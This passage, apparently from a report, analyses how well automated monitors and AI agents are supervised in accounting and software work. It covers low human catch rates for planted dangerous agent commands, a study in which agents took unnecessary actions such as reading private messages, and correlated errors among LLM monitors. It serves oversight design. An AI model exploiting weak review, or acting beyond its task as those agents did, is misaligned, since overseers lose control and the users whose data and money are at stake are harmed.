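All these calculations need a value for q or f, and people usually estimate it from the failures they have heard about. Suppose the large company learns of only two of its 100 missed payments each year, because two honest suppliers return the money. Its staff would estimate the miss rate at a fiftieth of its true value. Using the formula, they would check payments without alerts only above $4.9 million, although the correct threshold is $98,000. An observer who knew the true rate would call them complacent, even though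 they had reasoned correctly from incomplete data.

A long clean record makes the error worse. If nobody would discover a miss, a poor monitor is as likely as a good one to go a year with no known misses, so a clean year is no evidence that the monitor is good. Yet each quiet month feels like further proof to its users. Metro Bank's committee made a version of this mistake when it dropped the staff's concern as unsubstantiated.

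When people check less, they also find fewer of the monitor's misses, so they see less reason to check more. If a monitor misses 100 bad payments a year, clerks who review a random 1% of the payments that raise no alert will find about one of them a year. If they cut the reviews to 0.1%, they will find about one every ten years. The number of known misses falls by 90% although the monitor hasn't changed, and a manager who looks only at that number might cut the reviews again.

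The person who does the check may also not be the one who bears the loss if it is skipped. The clerk spends the ten minutes today, while the loss falls on the company, possibly years later and under another manager. A clerk with a queue of suppliers waiting for payment could skip a check that is well worth $10 to the company and still be acting sensibly by the standards the company uses to judge clerks. Telling that clerk to be more vigilant wouldn't change the incentive.

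### Ignoring a monitor that is better than oneself

People also make the opposite error of overriding or ignoring a monitor that would have helped them. Suppose a clerk judges suspicious invoices correctly 80% of the time, a monitor does so 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether an invoice is wrong, the monitor is right in 86% of cases. A clerk who always follows their own judgement gets no benefit from the monitor. If the monitor were right only 60% of the time, the clerk would be right in 73% of disagreements and would be better off ignoring it.

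The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* measured how much people gain from automated aids. Participants made a series of judgements with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. They did better with the two more reliable aids, but they came closest to making the best possible use of the least reliable one. The best use of a very poor aid is to ignore it, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In other experiments, people used the aid very inefficiently even when it gave its judgements as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words.

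In the mid-1990s, Victor Riley asked students to decide whether characters were letters or numbers, and let them hand the task to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Gawron reports that only 35% used it in normal conditions and 50% when they were busier. Some of this reluctance was justified, since a system that is right half the time is no better than guessing. But the share using it didn't fall after it failed, and when Riley ran a similar experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using it throughout the failure. Whether people used the automation evidently depended on more than how well it was working. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer likewise found that people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid.

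Bainbridge gave two reasons from industry why people might override a good system. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work, and performance was worse than without the computer. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She connected this preference for manual control to skill. Operators who could run the plant themselves were confident they could take over when necessary, and had a standing among their colleagues that watching a screen would not give them.

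In an accounts department, the more common form of this error is probably to dismiss alerts because most are false, even when reading them saves far more money than it costs, as at the large company. A clerk who does this may still release every payment that raised no alert, confident that the monitor would have caught anything serious.

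## How far people rely on automated monitors and AI agents at work

Much of the evidence on complacency comes from students and pilots watching gauges. The evidence on people at work comes from experiments with practising auditors, a study of company filings, and records, mostly from programming, of how people supervise AI agents.

### What companies have handed to agents

EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, runs an audit platform that processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year. In April 2026 it handed part of that work to AI agents, according to Alkan, a business journalist writing for the accountancy body ACCA. The 1.4 trillion lines are the platform's total, not the agents' share. When Alkan wrote, the agents helped assign tasks, raise review notes, send requests to clients and answer questions about an audit. Agents that gather evidence and prepare workpapers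 were due later in 2026, and EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028.

The other three firms are making similar changes. KPMG has built agents into its audit platform, and Deloitte launched an agent platform in 2025. PwC says an "end-to-end, AI-integrated" process will be in place for audits of the 2026 calendar year. EY's *Agentic AI* describes a more ambitious design, in which agents would take in a client's transactions every day, reconcile them, request evidence from the client's systems and "escalate only unresolved items" to the auditors. Vasarhelyi expected something close to this in 1996. If EY builds this system, its auditors will be taking the lack of an escalation as a sign that the agents resolved an item correctly.

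Some banks and security teams already let software close alerts, as Starling Bank and Sophos do. But agents were still rare in most business work in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface, while finance, sales and customer service each accounted for a few percent at most. For *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who manage or automate business processes, and none had used such agents in practice.

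Adoption figures don't measure reliance. An auditor can use an agent without relying on it by repeating every step it took, and a clerk may rely completely on a monitor they have never opened. Starling's agent decides money-laundering alerts itself, while an analyst must confirm every closure the FIS agent recommends. A survey would count banks using either agent as adopters. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the software, or which checks they skipped because of it.

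### Whether auditors discount evidence from AI

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors identical evidence and changed only where the auditors thought it came from. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 senior associates at Big Four firms, with an average of four years' experience. They played the auditor of a fictional bank that had set aside money for bad loans. The audit firm's own evidence indicated that the bank had set aside too little and overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices.

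Half of the auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and half that it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups read that the firm approved of the source. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. In one version it applied market data in a uniform way, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement. The auditors then proposed a correction to the accounts. These were the average corrections:

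| Bank's method | Evidence from specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform procedure | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank had a tidy procedure, auditors proposed corrections worth 71% of the $28 million if the opposing evidence came from specialists, but only 40% if it came from AI. When the bank relied on judgement, the source made no significant difference. The tidy procedure was no more trustworthy, since the bank's figures and the potential for bias were the same in both cases. Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when the procedure was tidy, whether the opposing evidence came from specialists or AI. But they proposed smaller corrections as a result only when the opposing evidence came from AI.

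The result is somewhat fragile, because the combined effect of source and method was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Only 4% of the auditors had worked with AI on an audit, so the experiment also measured reactions to something unfamiliar. The pattern still matters for automated monitoring, because managers can usually produce an orderly explanation for an alert. If the purchasing manager answers the pump alert with a neat spreadsheet, an auditor may accept the explanation more easily than if a colleague had raised the same concern.

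Later experiments found that reliance depends on the kind of system and decision. Ulla and Commerford, in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, asked experienced auditors to evaluate a patent's value and people with business degrees to estimate one. When the value was very uncertain, both groups relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one, but the difference was much smaller when uncertainty was low. In the Gies College of Business's *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), Ulla adds that how a firm describes its system can significantly change how far people rely on it. A description is a poor reason to rely on a system, and a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when the firm last tested it.

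People also seem less forgiving of software than of people. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found that a record of high but imperfect accuracy increased reliance on an algorithm less than reliance on a human adviser. The gap was wider for financial reporting than for operating decisions. If a company publishes its monitor's error rate, staff may therefore trust the monitor less than a colleague with the same error rate.

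By contrast, in an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial executives whose own companies used AI accepted more of an auditor's correction when it came from AI than when it came from a person. The 115 participants, 62% of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers, assessed the value of a fictional company's patent. Familiarity with AI may explain the result, but companies that adopt AI may also employ executives who already thought well of it.

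### Whether automated testing makes other people check less

External auditors don't see most of a company's monitoring in operation, but they have to decide how much of their own testing it can replace. Malaescu and Sutton (2015), in *The Reliance of External Auditors on Internal Audit's Use of Continuous Audit*, gave 87 experienced external auditors a case in which a company's internal audit was either traditional or continuous. The auditors were willing to rely more on the continuous version, especially if the company had no serious control weakness the year before. They reduced total budgeted audit hours only when the company had both continuous auditing and no such weakness.

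More frequent testing doesn't always increase reliance. In a study described in Strategic Finance's *The external auditing view from outside*, 141 external auditors read that a company's internal auditors had missed a significant flaw in its controls. The company then introduced continuous automated tests, weekly automated tests or weekly manual tests. Both kinds of automated tests made the external auditors more willing to rely on internal audit, but the weekly automated tests had a larger effect. They also made the internal auditors seem more competent and objective, although the descriptions of their qualifications and independence didn't change.

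The researchers had expected continuous testing to do best. They suggest that external auditors may value the hands-on work of running a weekly query, or may doubt that internal auditors can handle a constant stream of alerts. The second concern is reasonable, given how often alarm floods occur. But an external auditor can't tell how many errors a test would miss from how often it is run or who runs it.

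Both of these experiments used hypothetical companies, but Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, studied real ones. American public companies must disclose material changes to their controls in their filings, and Ashraf searched these disclosures for terms such as "machine learning" and "automation". One retailer disclosed automated alerts about staff with privileged access to its systems. The study covers automation in general, not AI agents in particular.

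Companies that had introduced automation had 61.8% lower odds of reporting a material weakness, a control flaw serious enough to let a major error into the accounts. If 10% of similar companies without automation reported one, about 4% of those with it would. Oversight, as measured by audit fees and the number of audit committee meetings, rose in the first years after automation and then fell. Share prices also reacted worse when a company disclosed a weakness, but only in those later years.

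Ashraf interprets the results to mean that auditors and directors check new automation closely, then relax as they become comfortable with it, so the remaining failures do more damage. The data also fit a more benign explanation, in which automation makes audits cheaper and having fewer but more damaging failures may be a good trade. Companies report only the weaknesses someone has found, so reduced oversight could itself lower the count. Ashraf found that companies with automation also corrected past accounts less often and faced fewer investor lawsuits, which makes it less likely that missed weaknesses explain the whole improvement, although both outcomes also depend on someone discovering the error.

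### How often people approve what an agent does

The most detailed figures on supervising agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

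A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share. To find out whether people are really checking, somebody has to plant a command they should reject. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was replaced on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

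| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier's would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of the decline, but some of it may be because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

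Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting a real database. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much harmless work each reviewer would have blocked. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that companies shouldn't treat a series of human approvals as evidence that anyone checked.

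Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, and new users in 5%. Anthropic believes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention if they can tell when something is going wrong. People who keep using the agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

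*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven unnecessary ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could take, had to ask about or could never take.

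When asked, the first group approved 40% of the unnecessary actions, the second 46% and the third 67%. The third group had chosen "ask" for 81% of its rules, which postponed most of its decisions. Overall, it blocked 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% for the first group and 54% for the second. All three groups felt equally in control.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. The most relevant finding for companies is that people's feeling of control did not reflect how much they had blocked. A survey asking accounts clerks whether they feel in charge of an agent could be just as misleading.

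Other research has found too little reliance on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and rejected correct advice at rates of 45.1% and 44.4%. The kind of task may partly explain why these results differ from those for agents. People who have already reached an answer may want to defend it against the computer's advice. Someone asked to approve an agent's next step often has no view of their own, and clicking "yes" lets the work continue.

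### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's point that automation takes away the practice people need to step in. Supervisors of an agent must follow a long, fast stream of actions, judge each one as an expert would, and foresee its consequences, usually while doing their own work. As their skills and attention decline, they approve more of the agent's actions.

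Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, this training may reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to check. This prediction depends on developers treating approval as evidence of good work.

The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that attention declines during long periods of supervision. The laboratory studies of complacency and the falling catch rates in Anthropic's experiment support this, but a rest or a change of task might restore attention. The other is that people lose skills and still lack them after the agent is gone. The best test would follow two groups for months, one supervising an agent and the other doing the work by hand, then compare how well each finds errors.

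The studies of skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues cite provide weaker evidence than that, and neither concerns business monitoring. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at colonoscopy after exposure to AI. Their study was observational and covered several medical centres, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the results. The doctors also still carried out the examinations themselves, which is different from watching an agent do a job. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) reported lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that could mean only that the writers were doing less of the work at the time.

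Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions in Claude Code by some 235,000 people and used a model to rate each user's knowledge of the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices still achieved verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Knowledge of the task seems to help people recover when an agent goes wrong, as Mitchell and colleagues assume.

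When partial success was counted, however, most of the benefit came from basic competence. Novices achieved at least partial success in 60% of troubled sessions, while users from intermediate to expert level did so in 80% or 81%. An expert whose skills decline slightly may therefore lose less than a beginner who never becomes competent. A model rated both expertise and outcomes from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more knowledgeable. The analysis also compared different people and did not track anyone's skills over time.

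Accounting may soon test the point about beginners. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is arriving first in the tasks that used to train junior staff, such as reconciliations and document review. Juniors will increasingly judge a machine's findings without having done that kind of work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work goes on. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests some adaptation but doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

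Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that people seldom read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. Better displays also can't make up for shifts that are too long or reviewers who don't know the subject. Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes to both the software and the job, including automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. Anthropic's results support that recommendation, since software handled the routine requests far better and people were much more critical of plans.

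### What practitioners and regulators report

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners oversee AI assistants. Some set limits in advance, some follow the work as it happens and others review the result. They describe checking more or less closely depending on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. The influence of time pressure is worrying, because an agent is no more reliable when its supervisor is busy. The paper also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that treats past approvals as permission for future actions could therefore keep allowing actions that people approved only because they were tired.

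Business practitioners interviewed by Vu and colleagues worried that over-reliance on AI agents would weaken human judgement. They wanted people to oversee critical decisions, and suggested starting agents on simple tasks and granting more autonomy as trust grew. None of them had used such agents, so these were expectations based on older automation. A weakness of tying autonomy to trust is that trust can grow because an agent is doing well or because nobody has noticed its mistakes.

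Audit firms say their people remain responsible. EY's Paul Goodhew told Alkan that AI can find information faster but that audit professionals decide whether it is accurate, relevant and appropriate. Auditors are supposed to work this way, but the experiments above give reason to test whether they do. Companies also seem unsure of their own arrangements. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders by Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI governance, 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Only one in five had tested a plan for responding to AI failures.

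Regulators have worried about both underreliance and overreliance. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites American regulators' earlier criticism that auditors relied too little on human specialists, as well as a concern that they would rely too much on advanced technology. By December 2025, the acting chair of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, had warned that overreliance on AI threatens auditors' professional scepticism, according to Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*.

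The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, has made AI tools in audits a supervision priority for 2026. In December 2025 it published 12 "building blocks" for controlling audit tools, which Alkan describes as a shared benchmark for governance, data quality and security. A firm could do well on all three without knowing whether a tool improves its audits. To find out, it would have to compare the errors auditors find with and without the tool, including errors the tool misses.

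## Testing the monitor for what it misses

A company can't learn anything about the records its monitor clears by reviewing alerts. In the base-rate example, the large company's first monitor clears 979,120 payments a year, including 100 that are wrong. If 9,000 of those cleared payments were wrong, clerks would still find 900 errors among the alerts, but the monitor would catch only 9% of wrong payments instead of 90%.

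A company can't reliably estimate how many errors its monitor misses from the few that surface on their own, because a supplier who sent a false invoice won't report it. The company has to look for missed errors. It can check a sample of cleared records, plant errors of its own, run a second monitor on the same data, or regularly test the monitor on cases with known answers.

### Sampling cleared records

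The most direct test is to pick cleared payments at random and have a clerk compare each one with its order, delivery record and invoice. If a share p of the cleared payments is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which gives statisticians their "rule of three":

no misses in n random records → 95% upper bound on the share of misses ≈ 3 ÷ n

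Suppose clerks check 300 of the 979,120 cleared payments and find nothing wrong. The upper bound on the share of cleared payments that are wrong is then 1%, or about 9,800 payments. If the monitor missed that many, it would be catching only 8% of wrong payments. The clerks would also be very likely to find nothing if the monitor had missed 100 wrong payments, because about 97% of such samples would contain none of them.

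Larger samples get expensive. Clerks would need about 2,900 clean checks to bring the bound down to 1,000 misses, and about 29,400 to bring it down to 100. At $10 a check, the larger sample would cost $294,000, more than the $200,000 that 100 misses cost the company. The rule also assumes that clerks recognise every wrong payment. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. Clerks should draw the sample from the ledger, not from the monitor's database, because the database leaves out invoices that failed to reach the monitor.

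Clerks find more misses per hour if they check where misses are likely, such as just below the alert threshold. Banks call this "below-the-line testing". Suppose 20,000 cleared payments scored just under the threshold, and 60 of the 100 misses are among them. A thousand checks in this group would find about three misses, while a thousand checks spread over all cleared payments would usually find none. The result also helps the company set its threshold. About 0.3% of the payments in this group are wrong, below the 0.5% at which a $10 review pays for itself, so the company should leave the threshold where it is.

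These checks can't find errors that the monitor scored as entirely normal, such as a pump invoice that matches a falsified delivery record. The company therefore also needs to check a random sample of the other 959,120 payments and keep the results of the two samples separate. Three misses in 1,000 payments near the threshold suggest about 60 in that group. If a sample of 1,000 from the rest contains no misses, the rest could still include up to about 2,900. Someone who pooled the samples and reported three misses in 2,000 would estimate about 1,500 misses in total, 15 times the true number.

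Auditors often sample by value, giving every dollar the same chance of selection, so a $200,000 payment is 100 times as likely to come up as a $2,000 one. By the rule of three, if 300 draws turn up no errors, probably no more than about 1% of the money went on payments that were entirely wrong. This method suits a company worried about large losses, but it will rarely catch a supplier who overcharges by small amounts. Alerts that an AI agent has closed need a separate sample, like the one Sophos took.

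### Planting errors

Random sampling takes many checks because real errors are rare. A planted error is a fault that the company puts into the data on purpose to see whether anyone catches it. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95% range for its detection rate is roughly 83% to 94%. The clerks know from the alerts that it caught 900 real errors, so if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, it missed between about 50 and 190. That estimate is far more precise than the one from 300 random checks that found no errors, which could not rule out as many as 9,800 missed errors.

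But the range is valid only for the mix of errors the company planted. Suppose the 100 planted errors were 50 duplicate invoices, all of which the monitor caught, and 50 short deliveries, of which it caught 40. If 80% of the company's real errors are short deliveries and the rest are duplicate invoices, the monitor catches about 84% of real errors, not 90%. And if nobody planted a falsified delivery record, the test provides no evidence about that kind of fraud. These limits matter less when comparing monitors, as in the hospital procurement study, because every model faces the same errors.

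Planted errors should go into the source system so that they test the data feed as well as the detection rules. Someone outside the accounts department has to keep a list of them, make sure no money is paid out because of them, and remove the false records before they reach the accounts or the data used to train the monitor.

Airport security is a well-documented example, though the monitors tested are people rather than software. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and then reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. They then asked 51 screeners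 to rate how realistic 600 of the images were, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places a terrorist would be unlikely to choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The images are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on them also do better on a separate certification test. The images were much more realistic inside bags, where 8% had a problem, than among loose items in a tray, where 65% did. A company planting false invoices could similarly ask experienced clerks which ones they would recognise as fakes.

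Undercover tests have produced much worse results. In 2015, ABC News reported that US government teams got weapons or explosive materials through airport screening 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, because the teams tested whole American checkpoints, not just how well screeners read X-ray images. But a company that tests only whether its monitor flags a false invoice could be just as wrong about whether anyone would stop the payment.

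Who runs the test also matters. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests in which local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff arranged for people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials already suspected that some local tests weren't really secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after the TSA discussed the results with the airports. An accounts department that plants its own errors has the same problem, since its clerks may hear about the errors or recognise a colleague's invented supplier.

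Planting can also stop without anyone noticing. The TSA turned off image projection on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no image projection results, and the agency had no process to check that every airport had reported. A company can avoid this by reconciling its planted errors the way it reconciles invoices. If 20 were due at West this month and nobody can account for them, the test has failed, even if the results elsewhere are good.

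The company should also keep some of its planted errors the same from year to year. The TSA replaced images that screeners nearly always caught and checked whether the ones they often missed were unrealistically hard. That is sensible, but it can change the average score even if the screeners haven't changed.

Planted errors may also make people better at spotting rare problems. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 planted Ts, with feedback after each, improved detection of the real ones without raising false alarms. When students had to look for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of them, detection of the other didn't improve. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter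 they had seen planted most often. Clerks who keep finding planted duplicates may likewise get better at finding duplicates but not other errors.

Planting errors may also help less than other uses of the same time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) simulated breast screening with volunteers who weren't radiologists, and compared planting targets with having a second person read every image. In its more realistic experiment, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, so people were more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. The main reason to plant errors is therefore to measure what the monitor misses.

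### Adding a second monitor

A company can also run a second monitor on the same records and see what it finds among those the first one cleared. If each monitor misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate is:

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both monitors would miss 5.5% of wrong payments, or 55 of the large company's 1,000, compared with ten if their misses were uncorrelated.

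Correlation also makes it harder to estimate how many errors remain, because the more errors two monitors both catch, the fewer seem to be left. The estimate uses a method from ecology, in which researchers estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each monitor catches 900. If the monitors are independent, they should have about 810 errors in common, and the estimated total is 900 × 900 ÷ 810, or 1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, however, they would have 855 in common, and the estimate would fall to 947. Together they would have found 945, so the company would conclude that about two errors remained when there were 55.

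AI models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

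Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

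Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the problem was worse among stronger models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each identified the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, the three models are worth 1.4 independent votes. The average correlation between strong models and much weaker open-weight models was only 0.07.

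A weaker model can therefore be the more useful second monitor. If monitors' misses were correlated like these judges' errors, two strong models that each missed 8% of problems would together miss about 4.8%, while a strong model and a weak one that missed 34% would together miss about 3.6%. The weak model would probably raise many more false alarms, though, so the company would have to weigh those too.

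Having the models vote would still leave errors, because the majority can outvote a model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When monitoring models disagree, it is safer to have a person review the case than to accept the majority's answer.

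None of these studies tested models on payments, so a company should plant its own errors and measure the correlation between its monitors' misses. If two monitors each miss ten of 100 planted errors, they should share about one miss if they are independent, while five or six shared misses would suggest a correlation of about 0.5. The estimate is rough with so few errors, but it's much better than assuming independence.

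A different source of evidence may help more than a different model. If the warehouse record is false, any two models that read it are likely to approve the invoice. A physical stock count could reveal the missing pumps, and a supplier's statement of account could reveal an invoice the company paid twice. Adding a second person doesn't guarantee an independent check either. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

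### Scheduled readiness checks

A monitor that passes its tests in March may fail in June because someone has updated its model or removed a permission. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) proposes regular checks for AI agents that employees without engineering training build for themselves. In its example, staff in a large aerospace company's legal department had built such an agent for sensitive work, but nobody could say how they would find out if it stopped working correctly, or who would be alerted.

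Their framework, from July 2026, has five elements:

- A dependency map lists what the agent needs, such as its model, tools, files, permissions and schedule, and who uses its output.
- A readiness contract sets the minimum conditions for treating the agent as working.
- Scheduled checks test those conditions at regular intervals and after relevant changes.
- Diagnostics classify each failure and estimate its effect on the work.
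- Lifecycle governance gives the agent an owner and sets rules for reporting failures, keeping records and retiring the agent.

For the pump manufacturer's invoice agent, the contract might require that the agent can open the records of all three plants and that a search for a known supplier returns that supplier's current contract. Its database queries should return the expected fields, its reports should contain every required finding, and a named employee should be responsible for it. If any condition fails, the company should stop assuming that no reported problems means no problems until someone has investigated, though some of the agent's answers may still be correct.

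Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor, itself an AI agent, that reads a description of another agent and the available evidence, then decides whether that agent is ready. They wrote down the expected findings for six test scenarios in advance, and the auditor's findings matched in all six. In four, it confirmed a fault, such as an unavailable document or an agent with no valid owner. In the other two, the evidence wasn't available, and the auditor correctly reported that it could not verify the agent's condition.

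This demonstration shows that the idea can work, but Levy and Berger did not estimate how many faults the auditor would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. They also wrote both the scenarios and the answers. None of the six scenarios described a healthy agent, so an auditor that never approved anything could have made the same decisions. The prototype also needs a separate scheduler to run regularly.

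The framework includes test cases with known answers, and a company can use the rule of three to estimate how many it needs. Suppose an update causes an agent to fail one in ten of the cases it used to pass. Five varied test cases would reveal this only 41% of the time, while 30 would reveal it about 96% of the time.

People who know when a check will happen can prepare for it. *Lessons for China and other Developing Economies* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi) describes how traders at the energy company Enron made their portfolios look less risky by manipulating trades around the day each month when the company measured risk. Routine checks of permissions and data can run at fixed times, but planted errors should arrive on days the staff can't predict.

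### Who checks the checker

Each of these tests can also fail. Levy and Berger acknowledge that their auditor is vulnerable to the same model changes and tool failures as the agents it assesses, and that they have no independent automatic check on it. They suggest testing the auditor on a fixed set of cases, comparing it with other agents, and collecting data on it from the platform it runs on.

Alles and colleagues considered the same problem with human auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. They call a company's own controls primary monitoring, the external auditor's work secondary monitoring, and oversight of that auditor tertiary monitoring. In the US, audit firms did part of this tertiary monitoring by reviewing each other's work. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, passed such a review during the scandal. When Alles and colleagues wrote, no major firm had ever given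 another a qualified or adverse review. A reviewer had to cover three years of a large firm's work and could hardly examine even one big audit down to the underlying data.

A company that uses continuous monitoring still needs outside review, because whoever sets up the monitor decides what counts as normal. If managers and auditors agree to treat a type of sham trade as routine, the monitor will let every such trade through. An auditor who is new to the company and reads the files by hand might at least ask about one.

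As a solution, the three researchers proposed a read-only log held by a third party, and they described it more fully in a 2004 paper. The log would record important transactions, selected actions by the company's controls, and the auditors' own procedures, including the benchmarks used in their automated tests. A regulator, a reviewing firm or a commercial data-storage company could keep the encrypted master copy. Reviewers could search the log, but neither the company nor its auditor could change it.

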